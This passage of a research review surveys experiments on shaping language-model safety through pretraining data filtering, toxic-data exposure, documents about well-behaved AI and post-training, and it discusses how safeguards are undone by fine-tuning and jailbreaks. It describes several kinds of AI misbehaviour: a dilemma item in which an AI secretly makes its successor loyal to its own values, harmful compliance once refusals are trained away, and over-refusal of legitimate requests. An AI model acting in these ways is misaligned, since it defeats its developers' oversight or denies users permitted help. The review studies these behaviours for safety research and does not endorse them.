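Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one with and one without text that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples.

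The filtered model scored 30.8% on WMDP questions, and the unfiltered one scored 33.7%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because it counts only the part of each score above the 25% that guessing would earn:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The drop was 2.9 percentage points. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge, so the experiment couldn't have shown a large drop. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, kept training until their baseline reached 50%. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code, though the results for mathematics were noisy. They didn't test whether further training would restore what the filter had removed.

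The study's comparison of six ways to detect harmful text may be its most useful part. The best detector on synthetic documents written by a language model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of written rules. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the team used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting text scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the unfiltered model did, and the small classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic samples, which means a developer can't judge a filter by the detector's accuracy and has to train a model to test it.

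OpenAI's results were less encouraging. For its open model gpt-oss, it reused a filter from an earlier model and cut several biology datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two performed about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

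This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the two models differed in other ways. Halving the hazardous text is also a much weaker intervention than removing all of it, because a fact that appears in many documents will usually remain in the other half. But the result shows that a developer can truthfully say it reduced the hazardous text in its training data without having measurably reduced the model's knowledge.

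### Filtering single tokens

A document can be harmless overall and still contain a few dangerous sentences. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from phrases scattered through the English web pages it was trained on.

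Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead. Their models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They labelled medical tokens with a tool that breaks a model's activations into features people can describe in words, such as references to health. They then trained a classifier that takes less compute on those labels and ran it over all the training text.

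They tested two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. In one, the model could still read a medical token as context but was not trained to predict it. In the other, the software also replaced the token with a marker, so the model never saw it.

The second method had the larger effect. Its largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The methods differed much less on two sets of medical exam questions, where both left models scoring near chance. In a test of written answers, one model trained on filtered text wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

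Filtering was also harder to undo than unlearning, which means training a finished model to remove its knowledge of a subject. At the largest model size, restoring performance on medical text took 13 times as many training tokens after token removal as after RMU, a leading unlearning method. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many as after RMU.

Some kinds of filtering can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about a subject, even though the model might seem to need knowledge of the subject to recognise them. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Models trained with token removal declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely declined ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think token removal makes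 the task easier because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would also explain why the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, which could be a problem for a developer who wants to block one branch and allow the rest.

### Mistakes in the labels

All these methods depend on finding the right text. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, even a slight increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing tokens more aggressively made up for a poor classifier in larger models, but it reduced performance on other subjects.

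Shilov and colleagues tried to contain the effects of the missed text rather than find all of it. They reserved part of a model's weights for a subject and let documents labelled with that subject change only those weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. Unlabelled documents on the subject also tended to affect the reserved weights, so this removed some of what the model had learned from unlabelled text. The method made training on general text about 6% less efficient.

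*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design that puts each sensitive subject into a removable module. A developer could then give virologists a model with the virology module and everyone else the same model without it. Producing five such versions would take five training runs with ordinary filtering but only one with the modular design. Roland and colleagues found that removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the subject's text out of the training data. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with size.

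That trend may not continue. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need ever more thorough filtering. Filtering is less likely to keep a procedure from a model that can learn it from three documents than from one that needs three thousand. Their review also finds that filtering has worked better for whole scientific fields than for niche topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. Some harmful knowledge may also be hard to separate from useful knowledge, since what a security engineer uses to defend a network overlaps heavily with what an intruder needs.

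### Training against the removed text

A model that is never taught a subject may still work out parts of it from related text. To counter this, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also made use of the documents they removed. They filtered medical documents out of the training text, up to 20% of all tokens, and at intervals during pretraining they trained the model to be worse at predicting the most medical of them.

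After every 50 normal training steps, DETER takes one step that raises the loss on medical text, which in simplified form is:

θ ← θ + cη∇L_med(θ)

The plus sign replaces the usual minus, L_med is the loss on the medical documents, and c controls the strength of the push. The researchers set c to 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

To measure tamper resistance, they counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before its loss on such papers fell to that of a model trained on unfiltered data. For the unlearning comparison, they applied RMU to a model trained on filtered data.

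| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

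At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much retraining as document filtering alone. General text prediction got only slightly worse, though the largest model lost somewhat more biology knowledge than under filtering alone. In a test on the smallest model, the suppression steps helped even without a filter but worked considerably better with one. DETER therefore supplements filtering and still needs a classifier to choose the documents.

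Every method failed within the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model. On medical exam questions, token filtering had caught up with DETER by the end of a longer attack. The researchers also pretrained each model only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

Token counts from different papers are hard to compare. After removing biology articles from a model's training text, Shilov and colleagues also measured how many tokens it took to match an unfiltered model's loss. It took at least 85 million, although their model was only a quarter of the size of Glarou and Jaggi's largest. The two experiments also differed in subject, text and training settings. The ratio between two methods in the same experiment is better evidence than either count, and in both papers that ratio favours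 intervening during pretraining over unlearning afterwards.

### Content and permission

None of these teams used a document's legal status to decide whether to remove it. Their results are evidence for selecting training text by content, but not evidence that using licensed data reduces a model's knowledge of weapons.

The experiments suggest that filtering by permission would be a poor substitute for filtering by subject. Shilov and colleagues made a model worse at biology by leaving out Wikipedia's biology articles, which carry the same licence as its other articles. To restore the medical knowledge they had removed, Rathi and Radford, and later Glarou and Jaggi, trained their models on medical papers from the Common Pile. A developer who filtered only by permission would have kept those papers.

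Permission may matter more for whether outsiders can check a filter. O'Brien and colleagues note that several large developers mention removing harmful text before training, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep such details private for competitive reasons and because they worry about copyright. Permission would ease the worry about copyright but would not change the competitive reasons.

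## Experiments that change how much toxic text a model reads

Several teams have varied the amount of toxic text (profane, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit) in pretraining to see how it affects what a model later writes. Removing abuse from the training text may make a model poor at recognising insults, because it has trained on few of them.

### The trade-off in early filtering

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion weights each, varying the age, sources or filtering of the text. They scored documents with Perspective, an automated tool that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a passage is to be toxic, and removed everything above a chosen score. Their strictest cut-off, 0.3, left 61% of C4, a widely used collection of cleaned-up web pages.

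Models pretrained on heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text when prompted to continue provocative passages. They were also the worst at identifying toxic text, even after the researchers trained each one on labelled examples. The models that identified it best were pretrained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents. A company that wanted a model to moderate comments would therefore have done better to include more toxic text in the pretraining data.

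Toxicity filtering also lowered scores on questions unrelated to toxicity, by an average of 2.7% at the strictest cut-off. Longpre and colleagues say this may be because less text remained. But they also tested a quality filter, which kept documents resembling books and Wikipedia. At its strictest, it removed more than half of C4, yet average scores rose slightly, so the loss of text probably isn't the whole explanation.

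The quality filter made the models' output more toxic, so respectable sources don't necessarily produce polite models. Books also contributed to toxic output. They made up about 7% of a text collection called the Pile, compared with 27% for general web pages, yet leaving out the books reduced toxic output more than leaving out the web pages. Leaving out Wikipedia, only about 2% of the text, increased toxic output. These are differences between single training runs, so the smaller ones may be noise.

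Longpre and colleagues recommended that developers use pretraining to make models good at recognising toxicity, and curb toxic output later. They did not test whether later corrections work better on a model that has trained on more toxic text.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, ran that test. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from scratch on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which took the total from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. The amount of C4 stayed constant, so any harm from adding 4chan text couldn't come from a shortage of clean text. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random starting points.

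They then tried to suppress toxic output without changing the models' weights, using a form of steering called inference-time intervention. It relies on attention heads, small components that combine information from different positions in a passage. The method goes as follows:

1. Run toxic and harmless passages through the model and record each head's activations.
2. For each head, train a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a direction in the activations that separates the two kinds of passage.
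3. Select the 30 heads whose probes are most accurate.
4. While the model is writing, push the activations of those heads away from the toxic direction.

Li and colleagues tested three steering strengths on two sets of prompts. Toxigen contains passages about minority groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences likely to draw out abuse. Perspective rated the output for toxicity, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises as steering damages the model's general ability to predict text.

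| Training text | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

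Without steering, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With strong steering, its Toxigen score fell to 2.63, compared with 19.82 for the clean model. But strong steering also raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means it typically gave the correct next token only about 54% of the probability it had given before.

The evidence for the method is stronger with weak steering, which brought the 4chan model's Toxigen score below that of the strongly steered clean model with almost no increase in loss. The advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts was much smaller. At medium strength, the 4chan model scored 14.28 with a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scored 13.33 with a loss of 2.88, which is roughly a tie. The team trained the probes for its analysis of the models on Toxigen passages, so steering based on similar probes may do unusually well on Toxigen.

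A 10% share worked best. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues say developers should find the right amount by experiment, and don't offer 10% as a general rule.

The benefit also depended on the correction method. After ordinary training on good answers, the clean model and the 10% model had similar Toxigen scores, 39.3 and 37.6. After direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, the scores were 38.9 and 27.5. In another test, the researchers used an automated search for text strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. The attack worked 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. Strong steering cut these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The 4chan text gave no protection by itself and only made a later safeguard somewhat more effective.

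### Why a frequent concept is easier to suppress

The proposed explanation starts from a shortage of space. A model represents many concepts as directions in its activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all j ≠ i

Each v is a direction vector of length one. An entanglement of 0 means the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another.

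Overlap matters because steering moves everything that shares the direction. Suppose a developer pushes an activation a away from the toxic direction v_t by an amount α, which gives a − αv_t. The strength of some other concept j in that activation was a · vⱼ, and it becomes:

a · vⱼ − α(v_t · vⱼ)

If the overlap between toxicity and, say, medical vocabulary is 0.8, a push of size α against toxicity also removes 0.8α from the medical concept. If the overlap is 0.1, it removes only 0.1α, so the developer can push much harder before the model produces nonsense.

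To see whether frequency affects overlap, Li and colleagues trained tiny models with a four-dimensional internal space on artificial sequences containing 12 patterns. For 12 directions in four dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. The common patterns had an average entanglement of around 0.8. Rare patterns were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards that average as the researchers made them more common in the training data. This is probably because errors on a common pattern add more to the total loss, so keeping that pattern distinct reduces the loss more.

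The language models showed a weaker version of the same effect. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The 4chan model also had more attention heads with very accurate probes, which matters because steering uses only the best heads. The explanation is plausible, though a model with four internal dimensions is much simpler than a chatbot.

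### Rewriting harmful pages

Rewriting harmful pages is another way to teach a model what abuse is, besides adding raw abuse. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and used another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite the harmful ones. Pages scored 1 to 3 became explanations that put the material in context. The worst pages became conversations in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, and then articles about why such requests are wrong. One original page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a parent explains the picture to a child. The original page labelled the image as public domain, so a permission filter might have kept the page unchanged.

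The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of pretraining text, then gave them all nearly the same safety training. Almost none of the models then complied with harmful requests, and the pretraining text seemed to make no difference until the models were trained further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

After the mathematics training, a model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and a model pretrained only on pages that scored 0 complied with 43.8%. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding the refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding the moral articles lowered it to 20.0%.

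Maini and colleagues reduced the rate to about 8% by also inserting a warning marker at random points in harmful passages during pretraining. As the finished model generates text, a procedure called SafeBeam compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. The 8% figure therefore reflects changes to both the training data and the way text is generated. Introducing the marker only after pretraining left the rate at about 30%, which suggests that the earlier exposure contributed to the reduction.

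The increase from 38.8% to 43.8% is evidence against a very broad filter. Keeping only pages scored 0 removes mildly sensitive material as well as abuse, and a narrower filter might not cause the same increase. The later improvements may not come only from the context added to the rewritten pages, because Llama 3.1 8B, which rewrote them, had already had safety training, and its rewrites may also reflect that training.

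### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on the earlier experiment, used the same rewritten data and model size as in that experiment for *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They switched models from safe text only to the mixture with rewritten pages and refusals at 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through each model's 600 billion training tokens. They trained one other model on safe text only throughout.

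The best time to switch depended on how the model generated its text. In ordinary generation, where the software picks each token at random from the ten most likely, the base models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that never switched was the least safe. After further training on mathematics problems, a switch at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, a switch at the very start worked best both before and after the mathematics training. The exception was an attack with specially optimised strings, against which SafeBeam worked much better on models that had switched at 20% or 60%.

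Probes told safe text from harmful text most accurately in the models that switched earliest, especially if the training text included warning markers. This fits the idea that exposure to a concept makes it easier to separate. But those models weren't the safest in ordinary generation. A clear internal distinction between safe and harmful text seems to help mainly when a method such as steering or SafeBeam uses it.

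Switching earlier also meant more safety text in total, so timing and quantity varied together. Sam and colleagues rightly point out that safety didn't rise steadily with quantity, but that doesn't fully separate the two effects. The models' average scores on general benchmarks stayed between 35.6% and 37.2%, so lower capability doesn't explain why some models were safer.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, controlled the amount of harmful text more carefully, in models of up to 3 billion weights. They left harmful documents in the training text and inserted short first-person comments, written to evaluate each passage against a set of written principles, into about 10% of all documents, split evenly between harmful and harmless ones. For comparison, they trained one model on the original text and another on the text without the harmful documents.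 They gave every model the same post-training.

Models trained with the comments resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a safeguard) better than either comparison model. Adding the comments only at the end of pretraining was enough to improve resistance. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, models chose better only if they had trained with the comments from the start. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one, which had also trained on five times as much text. The gains shrank if post-training used answers in a different voice from the comments.

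### Documents about well-behaved AI

Training text also contains many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction stories about villains to research papers about deception. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model comes to behave like the AI systems described in its training text. They compared four models of 6.9 billion weights. One trained on ordinary text, and another on text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

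Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the system's own values. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the bad action. The table gives scores on the 2,671 questions for which the team had written matching documents. In the last column, the model was also told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

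| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |

Adding documents about good behaviour cut the score from 45% to 9%. Before post-training, this model scored 35.5 percentage points lower than the ordinary one. After post-training, the gap was 21.7 points without the instruction and 24.2 with it, or 61% and 68% of the original gap. Removing text about AI lowered the score by only 13.8 points before post-training, and less than half of that reduction remained afterwards.

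A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% shows only a slight preference for the good action. The added documents may have created a preference on questions where there had barely been one. The team had also written about 2,800 documents about good behaviour for each question, which is close to training the model on the test. On 1,503 other questions with no matching documents, the score still fell from 40% to 6%, so the models hadn't just memorised answers. But when the researchers tried stories featuring kindly AI characters, the results were poor. Perhaps the documents have to be about the kind of decision in the test.

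Documents about bad behaviour made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training it did better than the ordinary model, much as 4chan text had made Li and colleagues' models easier to correct. This happened only if the documents appeared throughout pretraining. When the team added them near the end, the model did worse than the ordinary one after post-training, with a much higher score of about 45%. Tice and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for patterns like this.

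The improvement from the good documents lasted through another 728 million tokens of harmless training on Python and multiple-choice questions. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. They also lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. OLMo-3 7B, a model of similar size that another group trained without these documents, scored 15.2% without the instruction, so a developer can reach a low score by other means.

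Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a similar effect was much easier to undo. They worked with models of up to 110 billion weights and an invented job, choosing crews for trading ships. After pretraining, they trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the process with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

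The two results are compatible. The Python and multiple-choice training gave a model no reason to choose bad actions, whereas the 164 examples rewarded the behaviour that the charter documents were meant to prevent. Baines and colleagues also added their documents after pretraining, so they didn't test documents spread throughout pretraining. Their experiment suggests that documents about good conduct can determine how a model behaves when its later training favours neither good nor bad conduct, but lose much of their effect when that training encourages bad conduct.

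### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

Li and Maini and their colleagues similarly concluded from their results that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this applies only to a model's tendency to behave harmfully, not to dangerous knowledge of the kind they filtered out in *Deep Ignorance*.

An attacker has to supply less to make a model go along with harmful requests than to give it knowledge it lacks. A few sample exchanges in a prompt are enough to show a model how to comply, but they can't teach it virology.

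O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on two of Maini and colleagues' finished models, one pretrained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful material. They attacked both in several ways and measured how often each complied with 250 harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one when they trained both on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers, and it was much more vulnerable when they put examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which had quickly failed under further training in the biology experiment, worked here. They caution that the models were small and that larger ones may behave differently.

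The wider evidence is harder to line up, because the experiments measured different things.

| Experiment | Weights | What counted as harm | Effect of removing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Output that Perspective rates as toxic | Less toxic output, worse recognition of toxicity |
| Li and colleagues | About 1 billion | Output that Perspective rates as toxic | Less toxic output before steering, more after it |
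| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Complying with harmful requests | More compliance after mathematics training |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Completing or complying with harmful requests | Least safe base model in ordinary generation |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Choosing the bad action in a dilemma about AI | Fewer bad choices, with a smaller benefit after post-training |
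| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Correct answers about weapons-related biology | Less knowledge, which was slow to return |

Longpre and colleagues found that their filtered models wrote less toxic text, which rules out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that filtering has no effect on a model's propensities. The hypothesis therefore has to be limited to safeguards that last through later training and attack, which they didn't test.

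Among the experiments that did, those by Li and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues fit it best. Sam and colleagues' result also agrees, but it adds less than an independent experiment would because it comes from much the same team and data as Maini and colleagues' result.

The results from Tice and colleagues fit the hypothesis less well. Choosing the bad action is a propensity, yet removing text about AI reduced it, and a few points of the improvement survived post-training. The choice may depend on information about how AI systems behave, which would make it partly a matter of knowledge. But if every propensity that responds to filtering is reclassified as knowledge, no result could refute the hypothesis. It needs a way to classify a harm before anyone runs the experiment, perhaps by counting how many documents a model must train on to acquire it.

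The experiments also differed in model size. All those on toxic text used models of at most 3 billion weights, while the biology models had 6.9 billion, so the kind of harm and the size of the model changed together. A larger model might learn to recognise abuse from the few examples that a filter misses, which would reduce the downside of filtering, but it might equally learn to be abusive from them. A better test would remove both toxic and biology text from the training data of models of the same size and then attack the models in the same ways, which none of these teams did.

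If permission filtering happens to remove abusive forums from a developer's training text, the base model will probably be politer, but it may also be worse at spotting abuse and harder to correct. The remedies in these experiments could improve the model's conduct, but they could also weaken the developer's claim that all its training text was used with permission. Maini and colleagues rewrote ordinary web pages that they had not selected by permission, and Tice and colleagues generated their documents partly with commercial models from OpenAI and Google.

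## Experiments on post-training, and how it compares with filtering

Developers work on a model's conduct mostly in post-training, which is much cheaper than repeating pretraining. Post-training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but most of what the model learned in pretraining remains.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a man asks a model how to read his ex-girlfriend's messages without her knowing. A base model might continue with instructions or with more questions in the same style, as a forum page might. Post-training has to make a refusal more likely than either. It should also leave the model able to help the ex-girlfriend if she asks how to tell whether someone is reading her messages.

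Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one version of the process, the safety training of Beam, an open model with 501 billion weights. It began with example answers, as is usual. The developer pairs each request with a good answer and trains the model as in pretraining, except that the loss counts only the answer's tokens. Each training step makes the words of a refusal more probable after requests like the man's.

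Reflection AI had models, rather than people, write these examples from written principles. One model received the company's safety policy along with the request and produced several attempts, each with reasoning and an answer. A language model acting as a judge discarded attempts that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model then rewrote the remaining attempts so that the reasoning weighed the principles without reciting the policy. The training prompts left out the policy, so the model being trained had to learn to refuse without it. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the examples at this stage.

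Ratings come next. In the classic method, the model writes two answers to the man's request and a person says which is better. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a refusal scores 2 and a set of instructions scores 0, the formula predicts that people will prefer the refusal about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

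To assess safety, Reflection AI replaced the human rater with an AI judge that passed or failed each answer. An answer passed if it refused a harmful request or steered the user towards something safer, or if it answered a harmless request. When a request was disguised, Reflection AI also gave the judge the intention behind it, which made its verdicts more accurate.

Reflection AI did all this on a separate copy of the model, which it calls a teacher. It trained another teacher for coding and similar work, then trained the final model to imitate both.

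### Measured effects

The company tested Beam on 1,500 conversations written by people, 100 for each of 15 kinds of harm. Beam refused or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests and responded acceptably to 87.7% of clearly harmless ones. It did less well on less clear-cut requests, refusing or redirecting 83.4% of harmful ones that had an innocent-sounding purpose and responding acceptably to 70.8% of sensitive but legitimate ones. The ex-girlfriend's question might well fall into that last group.

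The later stages of training had opposing effects. Reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate on harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the model trained on example answers, but it cut helpful answers to harmless requests by 10.5%, possibly because it used five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Merging the two teachers then lowered refusals by 4.4% and raised helpful answers by 9.9%. If these changes compound, the net effect was about 3.5% more refusals and 1.6% fewer helpful answers, so most of the released model's caution was already present after training on example answers.

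Reflection AI in effect trained Beam for this test by using a similar scoring rule. On a benchmark from SecureBio, an outside group, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, compared with 83.3% in the biological weapons part of the company's own test. The questions differ, so the gap doesn't prove that the company's figure is inflated. Beam still came second among 13 open models on SecureBio's benchmark, and ten of the others refused 35.9% or less. Those ten had broadly similar biology knowledge, so developers' choices in post-training probably explain much of the difference.

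### What post-training changes inside a model

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that a model relies on when it complies with harmful requests. They collected harmful answers from models whose safeguards they had disabled, and gave each weight W a score:

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

L is the loss on the harmful answer. A negative score means that zeroing the weight would make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers zeroed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

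Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful compliance, even when the researchers used methods that normally get round a model's refusals. Weights identified from requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and for instructions on hurting people. The altered models kept most of their general ability, but they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions.

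This separation between harmful compliance and other abilities appeared mainly in models that had been through safety training. In OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, the separation emerged gradually and was clearest after training on preferences between answers. A version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions, but without explicit safety training, showed no separation once the researchers disabled its refusals.

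Post-training therefore seems to do more than add a polite refusal at the start of an answer. But the altered models could still recognise a harmful request and explain its dangers. Further training on harmful examples also largely restored their compliance. Orgad and colleagues conclude that they had disrupted how the models produce harmful answers without erasing the knowledge behind them.

### How quickly safeguards fade

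Rates like Beam's describe a model as its developer released it. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of deliberate training are often enough to undo the safeguards in open models.

Training on harmless data can also weaken a safeguard, as training on school mathematics did in Maini and colleagues' experiment. The effect was large, but the models were small. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a study in which harmless fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower task) raised harmful responses by only 6.51%. The damage evidently depends on the model and the training, so a company that adapts an open model should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

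The effects of filtering lasted much longer in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment, but their longest attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 processors. An attacker with more equipment could run a much larger attack.

### Whether harm changes form

In 2022, OpenAI trained models on human ratings at scale and reported less toxic output among the benefits. Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026), in *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, argue that toxicity scores can fall while discrimination continues in a form the scoring software cannot detect. They gave OpenAI models 15 sentence openings, such as "Women can" and "Men should", and collected 450,000 completions. They count 15 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5, but GPT-5 appears twice, with and without an instruction to complete the sentence.

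Software that groups texts by topic found 15 clusters about rape, with 14 in GPT-2 and the earlier GPT-3 models and none in GPT-4 or GPT-5. Wyer and colleagues accept that the explicit material disappeared, but argue that the harm changed form. Their argument relies heavily on mentions of breast cancer. When GPT-5 had no instruction to complete the sentence, it named breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 completions about men and in none about women. Three automated classifiers rated the texts in the relevant cluster as harmless.

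A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 was listing questions the user might have in mind. In the example they give, its response to "Men can" included the question of whether men can get breast cancer. People ask that about men because the answer surprises them, but they have little reason to ask it about women. When GPT-5 was told to complete the sentence, another difference between the sexes, in how often it used the language of equality, shrank from 20.4 percentage points to 0.9 in the opposite direction. The format of the prompt clearly mattered a great deal.

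The human reviewers' judgements don't support the idea that hidden sexism is growing either. The reviewers read completions that a sexism detector had flagged but a toxicity classifier had passed. They judged 76.9% of those from GPT-2 to be demeaning or stereotyping, compared with 69.2% from GPT-3, none from GPT-4 and 8.3% from GPT-5 without the instruction. They flagged none of the breast cancer texts. Wyer and colleagues reply that the harm is in what the model leaves out for one group, which no single text could show. That is possible, but a two-word prompt is a poor test of what a model tells women about their health.

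The statistical evidence is also thin. The gap between women and men on REGARD, a classifier of attitudes towards groups, grew with release date (a correlation of 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.81), while the gap in toxicity scores did not. A direct test of whether the two trends differed was inconclusive (p = 0.078). The comparison also cannot isolate post-training, since the pretraining text, model size and moderation changed between releases too, as Wyer and colleagues acknowledge. They come closest to isolating it by comparing two GPT-3 models. The one trained with human ratings had a REGARD gap of 0.019, compared with 0.084 for the other.

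The most persuasive finding is that, without the instruction, GPT-5 refused 11.52% of the prompts about women and 0.59% of those about men. A toxicity score would miss this difference because the refusals contain nothing offensive. Beam has trouble with sensitive but legitimate questions, which is a similar drawback and better evidence than the breast cancer cluster that safety training can reduce one kind of harm while causing another.

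### Emergent misalignment

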